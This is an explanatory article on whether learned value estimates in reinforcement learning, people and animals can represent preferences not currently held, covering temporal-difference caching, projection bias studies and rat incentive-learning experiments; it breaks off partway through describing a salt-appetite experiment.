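# Can Learned Value Estimates Represent Preferences the Agent Does Not Currently Hold?

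## What does it mean to represent a preference without holding it?

Suppose a hungry person is packing a bag for a long walk on a hot day. She wants the sandwiches, and a second bottle of water seems like unnecessary weight. By mid-afternoon she will want the water more than the food, and she more or less knows this, which is why she usually packs the second bottle. To pack well, she has to work out what things will be worth to her under a preference she does not have while packing.

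Economists and psychologists have studied how well people represent preferences they do not currently hold. Computer scientists face a version of this problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions earn the most of a numerical signal called the reward. If the reward for an outcome depends on the agent's condition, as the pleasure of water depends on thirst, then what the agent learns in one condition may be wrong in the next. Engineers who build machines to serve people also face the problem, because people's tastes change and the machines have to adapt. In each case, the question is whether a learned estimate of what things are worth can represent a preference that is not currently motivating the agent that has the estimate.

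### Believing, estimating and being moved

The packer can do three things with tomorrow's thirst, and each might be called "representing" it. She can believe that she will be thirsty. She can estimate what things will be worth to her then, for example whether having a litre of water on a hot ridge will be worth leaving a sandwich behind. She can also be moved by the thirst, so that she notices the bottle and reaches for it. Only someone who is moved in this way holds the preference.

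People often know that their tastes will change but estimate the change badly. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, conclude that people tend to see which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. The paper's term for this error is projection bias. They also mention shoppers who know that they should not shop on an empty stomach. Such a shopper has a true belief about her future tastes, but that belief may not improve her estimate of how much cheese she will want on Thursday.

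At her best, the packer estimates her afternoon thirst without being moved by it, but she still needs some motive to pack. Loewenstein and his co-authors use a model in which a person choosing now adds up the value of each future moment, judged by her tastes at that moment and perhaps discounted for delay. On this model, the packer's motive in the morning is concern for how her afternoon goes. She can use her estimate of her thirst to act on that concern without feeling thirsty.

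Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, discuss "incentive salience", a kind of wanting that makes a cue grab an animal's attention and draw the animal towards it. Its strength depends on the current state of the animal's body and brain. An animal that is not thirsty can correctly estimate what water is worth to a thirsty one without wanting water in this way.

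Some would separate estimating a value from being motivated by it less sharply. Shenhav argues in *The affective gradient hypothesis* that affect (roughly, feeling) is the only form of value that drives action. If so, the packer's estimate affects what she does only through something she feels now. A little worry about the afternoon would be enough, even if she isn't thirsty.

### Worth that depends on a state

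Loewenstein and colleagues write the utility of an outcome as u(c,s), where c is what the person gets and s is the state that determines her tastes at that moment, such as hunger, a mood, an addiction or a stage of life. For example, c might be living on dialysis, and s how used to dialysis the patient has become. *A normative perspective on motivation* (Niv, Joel and Dayan, 2006) applies much the same idea to animals. It treats motivation as a mapping from outcomes to utilities, so an animal that goes from hungry to thirsty switches from one mapping to another.

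In reinforcement learning, "state" usually means the circumstances the agent is in, such as its position in a maze. Dayan and Berridge use "circumstance" instead, to avoid confusion with states such as hunger and thirst. Here, "situation" means the agent's circumstances, and "state" means whatever determines its preferences.

An agent rarely gets its reward at once, so it needs a way to score an action whose payoff comes later. A value estimate does this: it is a learned prediction of the total future reward that follows from a situation or an action. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, give the standard definition, in which the value of a situation is the expected sum

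V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward in the present situation, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount γ makes later rewards count less.

Suppose an agent faces two levers. The left lever gives bread after two steps, and the right gives water after one. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, bread is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of its full value when the agent presses the lever, and water is worth 0.9 of its full value.

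| | When hungry | When thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| u(bread, s) | 10 | 2 |
| u(water, s) | 3 | 10 |
| Pressing left | 8.1 | 1.62 |
| Pressing right | 2.7 | 9 |

A hungry agent should press left and a thirsty one should press right, by a wide margin in both cases.

### How the agent learns its numbers

Nobody hands the agent this table. It has to learn the values of the levers by pressing them, and the usual method is to learn from prediction errors. Split a run on the left lever into three situations: pressing, waiting, and having the bread. The agent keeps an estimate for each, and all three start at 0. In each situation it computes

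error = r + 0.9 × V(next situation) − V(this situation)

and then shifts V(this situation) by some fraction of the error. Let that fraction, the learning rate, be one half. The agent is hungry throughout.

On the first run, pressing and waiting produce no error, since the agent expected no reward and got none. The bread produces an error of 10, and its estimate rises to 5. On the second run, waiting leads to a situation with an estimate of 5, so the estimate for waiting rises from 0 to 2.25. The estimate for pressing the lever stays at zero until the third run, when it rises to about 1.01. The value moves back from the bread to the lever, one situation per run. After many runs, the estimates settle at 10 for the bread, 9 for waiting and 8.1 for pressing. By the same process, the estimate for the right lever settles at 2.7.

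Sutton gave the first formal results for this family of methods, known as temporal-difference learning, in 1988. The methods are attractive partly because they need no teacher. They learn from the ordinary sequence of events, using each moment to correct the prediction made the moment before.

To choose a lever, the agent needs only two numbers, 8.1 for the left and 2.7 for the right. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call this caching. A cached value is a single number that sums up the long-run worth of an action, with no record of which outcomes, such as bread, it came from.

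When the agent becomes thirsty, its learned values are still 8.1 for the left lever and 2.7 for the right, so it presses left and gets bread. That press is worth only 1.62 to a thirsty agent, while pressing right would have been worth 9. The agent had learned the correct value of the left lever for when it is hungry, but that value doesn't change with the agent's state.

The agent can recover through experience, but slowly. If it keeps the same learning rate and always presses the lever with the larger number, its first two thirsty presses leave the 8.1 unchanged, because bread's lower value has to propagate back to the lever, just as its higher value did. The left lever's value drops below 2.7 only after the eighth press. Millidge and colleagues note that, in general, a temporal-difference learner has to experience a reward in the new state before it can update its estimate. Similarly, Niv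 and colleagues suggest that habits can direct behaviour properly only in the motivational states that were present during training. They add that a new state may still "energize" habitual actions in general. Thirst might therefore make such an agent press the bread lever harder.

### Looking a value up and working it out

An agent can avoid the eight bad presses by planning. A planning agent stores a model of the world, in this case that the left lever leads to bread after a wait and the right lever leads to water. To choose, it traces each lever to its outcome, takes the value of that outcome in the relevant state, discounts it for the delay and compares the results. A thirsty planner gets 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 for left and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for right, so it presses the right lever on its first try. Because it recalculates these values for each choice, a change in the value of bread immediately changes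 the value of the lever that leads to bread.

An agent choosing between two levers has little reason to cache values. But the number of possible futures grows quickly with the number of steps, and Daw and colleagues point out that searching a deep tree of them takes time and memory and introduces errors. Looking up a cached value takes little computation. However, caching makes poor use of experience, since value spreads back only slowly from the bread to the lever, whereas a planner can apply a single new fact to every action it affects. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain has both systems and, for each action, uses whichever estimate is more certain.

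Planning solves only part of the problem. The thirsty planner got the right answer because it had the right-hand column of the table, which lists 2 for bread and 10 for water. If it had only the worths it found when hungry, it would arrive at 8.1 and 2.7 instead. An agent can find out by planning that the right lever leads to water, but not what water is worth when it is thirsty. Dayan and Berridge raise this difficulty for states that an animal has never been in. If the animal had sampled the outcome in that state before, the worth at the end of each branch could come from memory, but in a wholly new state it has no such memory.

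An agent can estimate values under a preference it does not hold only if it knows which outcome c an action leads to and has some source for that outcome's worth, u(c,s), at a value of s other than the present one. Caching does not retain the outcome, and planning alone does not supply its worth.

### Whose preference, and whose forecast

The question of whether an estimate can represent a preference the agent does not hold covers three cases, and evidence from one may not apply to the others.

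Someone packing for the afternoon forecasts what she will want later. She will have the same body and memory then, so she can draw on her past experience of thirst, but her present hunger may bias the forecast. Whether she was right depends on what she actually wants that afternoon.

A machine can forecast a person's wants without sharing them. A household assistant that orders groceries, for example, is never hungry, so it holds none of the preferences it deals with. Its own reward, the signal its makers trained it to obtain, might be the user's ratings, which are not the same as u(c,s) for the user. Inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or words so that a machine can act on it is called value learning, and it is difficult here because people's choices depend on the state they are in. If the user placed every past order while hungry, the assistant may well learn 10 for bread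 and 3 for water, and bring bread when the user is parched. It would then have the same wrong values as the lever-pressing agent, even though it was never hungry itself.

The lever-pressing agent forecasts its own rewards. Most engineers fix the reward for each outcome in advance, but some agents need rewards that change with their state. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define primary rewards as outcomes that fulfil physiological needs, and prove that in their framework seeking reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. The reward for an outcome therefore has to depend on the body's current state. A simpler example is a cleaning robot that gets more reward for charging when its battery is low. Such an agent's forecast is right if it matches the reward signal that arrives later, regardless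 of what anyone feels about it.

### Revaluing and foreseeing

Suppose the lever-pressing agent will become thirsty at noon. It has revalued the levers if, at noon, it immediately presses the right-hand one without first needing to taste bread and water while thirsty. It has foreseen their value if, while still hungry that morning, it can already assign the right-hand lever a value of 9 for the afternoon. Revaluing is enough when the agent can wait until its state changes before acting. Packing a bag for a climb requires foresight, because the agent must buy water at the shop at the bottom of the hill, before it gets thirsty at the top.

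Foresight can matter even over a step or two. Suppose the agent is hungry when it presses a lever and becomes thirsty one step later. When the outcomes arrive, bread from the left lever will be worth 2 and water from the right lever will be worth 10. If the agent values each outcome by its worth on arrival, the right lever is better, with a value of 9 against 1.62 for the left. An agent that can only revalue outcomes according to its present state will press left, because it values the left lever at 8.1 and the right at 2.7.

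Revaluing is itself difficult. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, reports that his children get grumpy rather than hungry after missing a meal, and are then shocked at the first bite to find how much they were craving it, so they needed food well before they revalued it. He describes two ways an animal's brain might do better. It may have learned a rule that takes the feeling of thirst as an input, so that the thought of a drink scores highly when the animal feels thirsty. Or it may have innate circuits that respond differently to the same prediction ("salt is coming") depending on what the body lacks. Both depend on the body's current state, and neither by itself would let a hungry animal work out what water will be worth to it tomorrow. The model that Millidge and colleagues propose has the same limit. It reweights stored values by current need, so using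 it to predict tomorrow's values would require replacing today's needs with tomorrow's.

An agent may also foresee a preference and then fail to revalue when the preference arrives. If Daw and colleagues are right that planning and caching run side by side, an agent could plan correctly at nine for its thirst at noon and then, after long training on the levers, act at noon on the cached value of 8.1. An experiment that makes an animal thirsty and then records which lever it presses tests only whether the animal revalues, and the animal could pass without being able to foresee anything.

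## How badly do people predict what they will want in another state?

Loewenstein and colleagues expressed projection bias as a formula for calculating how far the hungry packer will misjudge her afternoon thirst.

### A forecast that stops short

Let s be the state the packer will be in when she gets outcome c, and let s′ be her state now. Her forecast of what c will be worth to her is

predicted utility = (1 − α) u(c,s) + α u(c,s′)

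Alpha, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight a person gives to her present taste when she predicts her future one. At 0 she predicts perfectly, and at 1 she expects to keep wanting exactly what she wants now. In between, she predicts the direction of the change correctly but underestimates its size.

Suppose again that bread is worth 10 and water 3 to a hungry person, while to a thirsty one bread is worth 2 and water 10. If the packer is hungry and her alpha is 0.4, her forecasts for the thirsty afternoon are

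water: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2

bread: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2

If she has room for only one, she correctly takes the water. But she expects the water to be better than the bread by only 2, when it will be better by 8, so she may not bother to walk back for a bottle she forgot. She would wrongly choose the bread only if alpha exceeded 8/15, or about 0.53. A person with a sizeable bias can therefore make many correct choices, and an experiment that records only choices can miss the bias.

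In the model, the packer knows how thirsty she will get and misjudges only how thirst will change her tastes. Loewenstein and his co-authors say the reverse assumption would make little difference. They also admit that a single alpha is too simple. It implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted is just as bad at predicting thirst as at predicting a cocaine addiction, and it can't represent people predicting hunger well when full but fullness badly when hungry. An alpha from one experiment therefore describes one kind of prediction, and applying it to another kind requires separate evidence.

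### Next week's snack

Showing that hungry people buy more food is easier than showing that they have mispredicted anything. In a study by Gilbert, Gill and Wilson, which Loewenstein and colleagues describe in an early draft of their paper, some shoppers ate a muffin before shopping. Items not on their shopping list made up 34 per cent of their purchases, against 51 per cent for shoppers who had no muffin. But the hungrier shoppers may have wanted something to eat on the way home, which would not involve a forecast.

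Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, avoided this problem by fixing the time of eating. They offered 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, to arrive in a week. People could ask for fruit or for something less healthy, such as crisps or a chocolate bar. Half of them chose straight after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. Read and van Leeuwen also told each person whether the snack would come after lunch or late in the afternoon, which made four groups of 50. The table gives the percentage in each group who asked for an unhealthy snack.

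| | Will be hungry | Will be sated |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry now** | 78 | 42 |
| **Sated now** | 56 | 26 |

People who expected to be hungry asked for more junk food, whether or not they were hungry when they chose, so they did take their future hunger into account. But people who were hungry when they chose also asked for more junk food, although their hunger that day had no bearing on what they would want in a week.

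Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people whose state would be the same next week showed their true tastes. On that assumption, the true figures in the table are 78 per cent when hungry and 26 per cent when sated, a gap of 52 points. Sated people choosing for a hungry afternoon reached only 56 per cent, which is 22 points too low, so alpha is 22/52, or about 0.42. Hungry people choosing for a sated time came down only to 42 per cent, which is 16 points too high, so alpha is 16/52, or about 0.31. With 50 people in a group, the difference between the two alphas means little, and Read and van Leeuwen found no reliable sign that one direction is harder to predict than the other.

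One of the four figures is slightly uncertain, because a table in Read and van Leeuwen's paper implies 44 per cent where their text implies 42. The difference is one person, and using 44 would raise the lower alpha to 0.35. There is a larger discrepancy in the drafts that Loewenstein and colleagues circulated in 2000 and 2002, which swap the 42 and the 56. Using the swapped figures gives alphas of 0.69 and 0.58.

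All these alphas are calculated from shares of people, but the formula is about utilities. Sated people might reach 56 per cent because each slightly underestimates next week's hunger. They would also reach it if 58 per cent of them forecast perfectly and the other 42 per cent ignored the future altogether. The table can't distinguish these cases because each person made only one choice in advance.

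A more serious difficulty is that a change in hunger can't explain why some of Read and van Leeuwen's participants changed their minds. When everyone chose again from the full range a week later, between 62 and 82 per cent of those who had asked for fruit, depending on the group, took junk food instead, and hardly anyone switched the other way. By the counts in the paper, 92 per cent of the group that was hungry both times ended up with an unhealthy snack, and so did 70 per cent of the group that was sated both times.

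Read and van Leeuwen think people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. In their example, a virtuous option is worth 25 at once and 200 later, and a tempting one is worth 100 at once and 100 later. If everything that is not immediate counts for half, the tempting option is worth more today, by 150 to 125. If both options are a week away, everything counts for half, and the virtuous option is worth more, by 112.5 to 100. On this account, people knew well enough what they would want, but were willing to demand more restraint from themselves next week than today.

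A choice made in advance therefore mixes a forecast with a wish about how to behave. If the later choices show people's true tastes, no alpha between 0 and 1 fits the data, because the advance figures of 42 and 56 are both lower than the later figures of 70 and 92. The alphas of 0.31 and 0.42 avoid this problem because they come from comparing advance choices only with one another. That comparison shows that present hunger affects advance choices, but it doesn't fully show why, since hunger might weaken people's resolve to eat well next week without changing their forecasts.

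### The price of a mug

People have no virtuous reason to misstate the price of a coffee mug, so mugs give a cleaner test. People tend to value a thing more once they own it (the endowment effect). Loewenstein and Adler showed people a mug, asked them to imagine owning it, and had them write down the price at which they would sell it. Later they gave them the mugs and asked again. Loewenstein and colleagues report that 14 people at Carnegie Mellon University predicted $3.73 on average and then wanted $5.40, while 22 people at the University of Pittsburgh predicted $3.27 and wanted $4.56. Others who got a mug without making a prediction wanted still more, $6.46 and $4.98 respectively. Writing down a low prediction may have lowered the price people later asked, in which case the real error is larger than the measured one.

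Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein had owners and non-owners of mugs predict each other's prices, and paid them for accuracy. On average, owners wanted $6.37 and non-owners would pay $1.85. Owners guessed that non-owners would pay $3.93, and non-owners guessed that owners would ask $4.39. The actual prices differed by $4.52, so the owners' guess implies an alpha of (3.93 − 1.85)/4.52, or 0.46, and the non-owners' guess implies (6.37 − 4.39)/4.52, or 0.44. These alphas are calculated from prices rather than counts of people, and they are close to the ones from the snacks.

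They do, however, concern other people's tastes. Based on follow-up experiments, Loewenstein and colleagues say the error arises because people misjudge what they themselves would do in the other position. *Failures in Forecasting* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023) also reports that people project their own state onto others. Some participants did a tedious task for a shorter or longer time, then said how much more of it they were willing to do. Other participants, who had also worked on the task, guessed those answers. The guessers' own current tastes influenced their guesses, even though the experimenters had plainly put the two groups in different conditions.

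The mug prices have a further complication, which Loewenstein and colleagues work out in their 2002 draft. Suppose a mug lasts for two periods and is worth μ in each. Getting one brings an extra pleasure G, and giving one up brings a pain L, which is larger than G. Both feelings last for one period, and then the person gets used to things. An unbiased buyer will pay up to 2μ + G, and an unbiased seller will ask for 2μ + L. A biased buyer expects part of the pleasure to carry on into the next period, and a biased seller expects the same of the pain, so the prices become

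buyer: 2μ + (1 + α)G

seller: 2μ + (1 + α)L

The gap between them grows from L − G to (1 + α)(L − G). If this is right, the $6.37 partly reflects people's overestimate of how long losing the mug will hurt. The price that the experiment treats as true would then contain some of the error it was meant to measure. Any machine that infers people's values from their choices will have the same problem.

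### Getting used to things

The largest errors in the literature concern changes that take months or years. Sackett and Torrance asked people who were not patients to rate life on chronic dialysis from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). According to Loewenstein and colleagues, the average forecast was 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. A study of colostomies found the same pattern, with forecasts of 0.80 and patients' ratings of 0.92.

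In the formula, with s again standing for how used to dialysis someone is, healthy people mix the worth of dialysis to an experienced patient with its worth to someone on whom it has just been sprung. Call that second worth x. If projection bias explains the whole difference,

α = (0.56 − 0.39) / (0.56 − x)

The study doesn't report x, so we can't calculate alpha exactly. If x is 0.2, alpha is 0.47. If unaccustomed dialysis is as bad as death, x is 0 and alpha is 0.30, the lowest it can be on this scale.

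Comparing patients with healthy people is risky because the two groups differ in many ways besides their health. Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel avoided this problem by following the same people over time. They asked patients waiting for a kidney how good their lives would be in a year with a transplant and without one, then asked them a year later how good their lives were. Those who had received a kidney rated their lives lower than they had predicted, and those without a transplant rated theirs higher. A study of people taking an HIV test had similar results.

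Gilbert and his co-authors asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how they would feel at various times after getting or being denied tenure, and compared the answers with reports from people who had already been through the decision. According to the 2002 draft by Loewenstein and colleagues, the forecasts were fairly accurate for the period just after the decision, but the professors wrongly expected the joy or misery to last.

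In the model, misjudging how long a feeling will last is a form of projection bias, because the feeling fades as the person gets used to the new situation, and getting used to it is a change of state. Just after the decision, the professor is about as unused to it as she was when she made her forecast. Since s and s′ are nearly the same, the two parts of the formula nearly agree and alpha hardly matters. As the months pass, s moves away from s′ and the error grows, which matches the pattern in the tenure study.

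Writers on this subject also often cite a 1978 study by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, which found that people who had won an average of $479,545 in the lottery within the past year were about as happy as a control group. But nobody in the study forecast how happy a win would make them, so it is evidence about adaptation, and it bears on prediction only if we guess what they would have forecast.

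### Hot and cold states

Psychologists use the term "hot-cold empathy gap" for the difficulty of predicting one's wants when the other state involves a drive such as hunger, craving or fear. A person in a cold state, calm or full, underestimates how much a hot state will affect her, and a person in a hot state may fail to imagine being calm again. Read and van Leeuwen explain the name by saying that people find it hard to imagine being their later selves for much the same reason that they find it hard to understand other people.

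The empathy gap and projection bias overlap, but each covers cases the other does not. Projection bias also applies to owning a mug or living with an illness, which need not involve a strong drive. The empathy gap concerns what people will do as well as how much they will value things. A smoker could be right about how good the next cigarette will taste and still be wrong about whether he will light it. The formula for predicted utility describes only the prediction about taste.

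Smokers make a good test because most of them decide to quit when they are not craving a cigarette. In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, Sayette and his colleagues assigned 98 smokers to three groups. One group predicted, while craving strongly, how they would respond to a strong craving in a later session. A second group made the same prediction while craving weakly, and a third served as a comparison. The second group underestimated their later urge to smoke, although they had presumably felt cravings many times before. In *Trouble Quitting?*, the University of Pittsburgh's announcement of the results, Sayette said that smokers who are not craving "fail to appreciate just how powerful their cravings will be".

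Young children make a similar mistake with thirst. In 2006 Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff gave some preschoolers salty pretzels and then asked all of them whether they would like pretzels or water the next day. The thirsty children tended to choose water, while the others mostly chose pretzels. A very young child may, however, take a question about tomorrow as a question about now, in which case the answer isn't a prediction.

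The gap also shows up in a state as mild as curiosity. Loewenstein, Prelec and Shatto offered people either a candy bar or the answers to a short geography quiz. People who had to choose before trying the quiz took the candy more often than people who had already tried the quiz and become curious. In a further study, people asked to predict this choice underestimated how often they would choose the answers.

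Some of the evidence is weaker because nobody could observe how people behaved in the hot state. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which male undergraduates read about a date that suddenly stopped short of sex, and then said how likely they would be to behave aggressively. Those who had just seen arousing photographs put the likelihood at 70 per cent, and the others put it at 50. This fits projection bias only if the true figure for aroused men is above 70 per cent, as Loewenstein and colleagues concede in a footnote to the draft, and the experimenters could not check this.

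Nearly all of these studies ask people in a cold state to predict what they will want in a hot one. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that errors in the other direction are less common because people spend little time in hot states and plan little while in them. Such errors still occur, for example when a couple marries early in a passionate romance. The snack study is valuable partly because it tested both directions and found errors of about equal size.

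### Buying for today's weather

People in laboratory studies forecast for small stakes and often for the first time, so retail purchases are a better test of whether the error persists when people spend their own money. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) used records of orders for cold-weather items. Someone who orders a winter coat on a freezing day may overestimate how much she will want it later, and if so she should be more likely to return it. They found that a 30°F (about 17°C) lower temperature on the day of the order raised the probability of a return by 3.95 per cent.

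This is a small effect for a large drop in temperature, but returns are a well-chosen measure. If Conlin and his co-authors had counted only orders, the result could have meant that the cold had given people useful information, such as that last year's coat has worn thin. A person who buys a coat for that reason ought to keep it.

Busse and her colleagues studied much bigger purchases in *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, using data on more than forty million vehicle sales and four million house sales. The weather on the day of purchase strongly affected whether people bought a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car. Swimming pools and central air conditioning added more to the price of a house in summer. Buyers will own the house through many winters whichever month they buy it, so the season should have little effect on what a pool is worth to them. Convertible sales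 in fine weather are weaker evidence that buyers mispredict what they will want, because a sunny day is also a pleasant day for a test drive. The large number of sales in the data doesn't rule out that explanation.

Attention is a rival explanation. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* reports that people buy more air conditioners on hot days and fewer clothes dryers on hot, windy days, while the weather does not affect sales of appliances whose usefulness does not depend on it. On hot days, air conditioner buyers also search less before buying and end up with less efficient models. The study offers memory and attention as an explanation, since heat brings air conditioning to mind. Someone could buy an air conditioner for this reason without predicting her future comfort. The returns in the catalogue study do not rule this out, since people may also return coats they bought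 because the cold reminded them of coats.

Loewenstein and colleagues show that such errors need not cancel out, even if people buy too much on hot days and too little on cool ones. A person with only one chance to buy is as likely to err in one direction as in the other. But most people can go back to the shop, and undoing a purchase is harder than making one. A person can make a bad purchase after a single day of high enthusiasm, but she misses a good one only if her enthusiasm is low on every visit. Over time, people with projection bias end up with too many things.

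The newest estimate that resembles an alpha comes from Norway. In *Projection Bias in Durable Goods Investment*, Filippini and Garnache (2026) studied the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023, when electricity became much more expensive in some parts of the country than in others. In municipalities with high prices, new rooftop solar capacity rose by an average of 556 per cent a year relative to the rest. They estimate that households put about 70 per cent of the weight on current prices when judging whether panels would pay off in the long run. In a conference summary, they estimate that this error cost €110 million to €212 million.

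The Norwegian figure of 0.7 is about prices, so comparing it with the 0.42 from the snacks doesn't show that the bias is worse when the stakes are higher. A household can know exactly what it will want in ten years and still be wrong about what electricity will cost. Both errors give too much weight to the present, and they may have a common cause, but only a mistake about one's own tastes is a failure to represent a preference one does not currently hold.

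### Other explanations, and two awkward cases

The studies of illness rely on people's ratings of their own lives, and patients may use the scale differently from healthy people. After some bad months, a patient may give 0.8 to a day they would once have rated 0.6. Their ratings would then rise even though their life had not improved, and the healthy forecasters might have been right. Following the same people through a transplant does not solve this problem, because a person's use of the scale can change over a year. Loewenstein and colleagues reply that the difference between patients and others grew when Baron and his co-workers made the scales more precise. If vague scales had produced the difference, it should have shrunk.

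Another possible explanation is the focusing illusion: people asked about dialysis think only about dialysis and forget the parts of life it doesn't affect. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson tried a range of exercises meant to widen people's focus. The exercises lowered healthy people's ratings of life with an illness, moving them further from patients' own ratings. So focusing on one feature does not seem to explain the error about illness, though it could still matter elsewhere.

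Neither explanation applies easily to mugs. A price in dollars means the same to a person before and after she gets the mug, and there is little else for her to overlook when she values it. The small laboratory studies are therefore useful despite their trivial subject matter, because they show the same pattern as the medical studies in a setting where the usual objections are weakest.

Loewenstein and his colleagues acknowledge one exception, which is noise. People who move next to a busy road seem to expect to get used to the noise, but some studies find that they grow more irritated over time. If those findings hold up, these people mispredict the direction of the change, and no alpha between 0 and 1 can describe their predictions.

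Boredom fits the model at least as poorly. Read and van Leeuwen mention that Kahneman and Snell found people greatly overestimating how tired they would get of a food or piece of music they had repeatedly. In related work, people choosing several snacks in advance asked for more variety than they wanted when the time came. These people expected their tastes to change more than they did, which would require a negative alpha. They seem to have held a mistaken theory about themselves, roughly that one always tires of things. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that forecasts generally depend on such theories, and that people's theories of their own motivation are often poor. If so, projection bias is a common forecasting error, and perhaps the usual one for hunger and illness, but not a universal one.

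Perez-Truglia and Rubião (2026), in *Is Money Overrated?*, similarly explain another error, which is overestimating what more money would do for us. In their model, people make this error because they learn from a mistaken picture of how income affects satisfaction. They can make it without projecting their present state onto the future. The preregistered experiment asks people how much satisfaction they expect from extra income and gives some of them, chosen at random, the scientific evidence on how income affects satisfaction.

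### Helping people forecast better

Practice alone does not seem to remove the bias. The office workers in Amsterdam went from hungry to full every working day, yet their current hunger still affected the snack they chose for the following week. People are just as familiar with ownership and craving, and they mispredict the effects of those too. One reason may be that the mistakes are hard to notice. By the time the unwanted food spoils, the shopper is no longer hungry and may not connect the waste with how she felt in the shop.

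When Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson got healthy people to think more carefully about how patients adapt, the healthy people's ratings moved closer to the patients' own. This counts against the idea that the whole difference comes from how people use the scale, since thinking about adaptation should not change what a 0.5 means.

Knowing someone in a situation may also help people predict what it is like. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study by Cohn in which people estimated how much of the time paraplegics and lottery winners are in a good mood one month and one year after the event. People who knew no one in either group gave nearly the same answer for both dates, while those who did expected a good deal of adaptation. Cohn compared existing groups, which may have differed in other ways, but people could plausibly learn what a later state is like by seeing a friend live in it.

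A rule can also remove the need for a forecast. In their 2000 draft, Loewenstein and colleagues suggest mandatory cooling-off periods for decisions that people often make in a hot state and find hard to reverse, such as buying a car from a dealer who has got them excited about it. A few days later the buyer has calmed down and can judge the car again without having to imagine being calm. They argue that this would also give dealers less reason to excite buyers. But waiting can't replace foresight when the later state arrives only after the decision. A student deciding whether to try a first cigarette, for example, won't know what the craving is like until she has it.

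## Do animals know the worth of things for needs they do not feel?

Researchers can't ask a rat what it will want next week, as they could a person, so they change what it needs and watch what it does. Two well-known experiments that did this seem to contradict each other. In one, thirsty rats acted as if they did not know that sugar water relieves thirst. In the other, rats that were short of salt for the first time in their lives rushed towards a signal that had only ever been followed by a mouthful of disgustingly salty water.

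### Sugar water for a thirsty rat

In the late 1980s the psychologists Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned a sugar solution and the other food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and put them back in the chamber. Neither action now produced anything, so the rats could rely only on what they had already learned.

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) reports that thirsty rats favoured the action that had earned sugar solution only if they had previously had a chance to eat the pellets and drink the solution while thirsty. Otherwise, it made no difference which reward they had trained with, although a rat that remembers which action earned the solution would be expected to favour that action when thirsty.

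The lever and chain were absent during these thirsty tastings, so the rats can't have formed a habit of pressing for sugar when thirsty. They learned what the solution was worth in that state and combined this with what they knew about the lever. The tasting worked even when it came after the training. In a further experiment, drinking the sugar solution while thirsty was enough, but drinking plain water was not. The rats had to try that specific drink in that state, and psychologists call what they learned from doing so incentive learning.

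In the notation used earlier, the untutored rats knew that the lever led to outcome c, but had no u(c,s) for thirst and kept using the one they had learned when hungry. Their mistake resembles projection bias, in which a person relies on her present tastes, except that the rats relied on the tastes of a state they had already left.

Lopez and his colleagues tested whether rats need the same lesson about a state as ordinary as having had enough to drink. For six days, 32 rats alternated between 22.5 hours without water and free access to it. On three of those days they tried a new drink, either a lemon-flavoured carbohydrate solution or sugar water with a little quinine. Half the rats tried it on thirsty days and the other half on sated days. All of them then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. Before an unrewarded test, half of each group could drink as much water as they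 liked, and the rest stayed thirsty. The table shows average presses in the test as a percentage of those in the last training session.

| | Tested thirsty | Tested sated |
|---|---|---|
| **First tried the drink thirsty** | 53 | 107 |
| **First tried the drink sated** | 66 | 40 |

When sated, only the rats that had previously tried the drink in that state pressed less. The difference between the other sated rats' figure of 107 and the thirsty rats' figure was not statistically reliable, with eight rats in each group. When the lever started to deliver the drink again, both sated groups pressed at a lower rate, relative to their training, than the thirsty groups. So the drink was worth less to sated rats, but those that had never tried it in that state did not act on this until the lever delivered it again.

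The rats might have come to like or dislike the chamber rather than to value the drink, so the same team trained another 36 rats to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for the other. Each rat had first tried one of the drinks when sated and the other when thirsty. When tested sated, the rats cut back mainly on the action that had earned the drink they had tried when sated. Both drinks had come in the same chamber, so a feeling about the chamber can't explain the difference. Balleine had already found the same pattern with food pellets and hunger.

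One exception may help explain the rule. Rats trained while thirsty and then made hungry favour an action that earned sugar over one that earned salt water, even without a separate chance to taste them while hungry. A likely reason is that thirsty rats eat less dry food, so they were already somewhat hungry during training and would have learned then what sugar is worth to a hungry rat.

### A sudden taste for salt

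In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) gave their rats no such chance to learn. The 12 rats had never been short of salt. From time to time, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and a tube in the rat's mouth then delivered a squirt of 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. The rats could not prevent this, and pressing the lever did nothing. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever signalled nothing.

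After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The next day, they presented the levers again without any squirts of sugar or salt.

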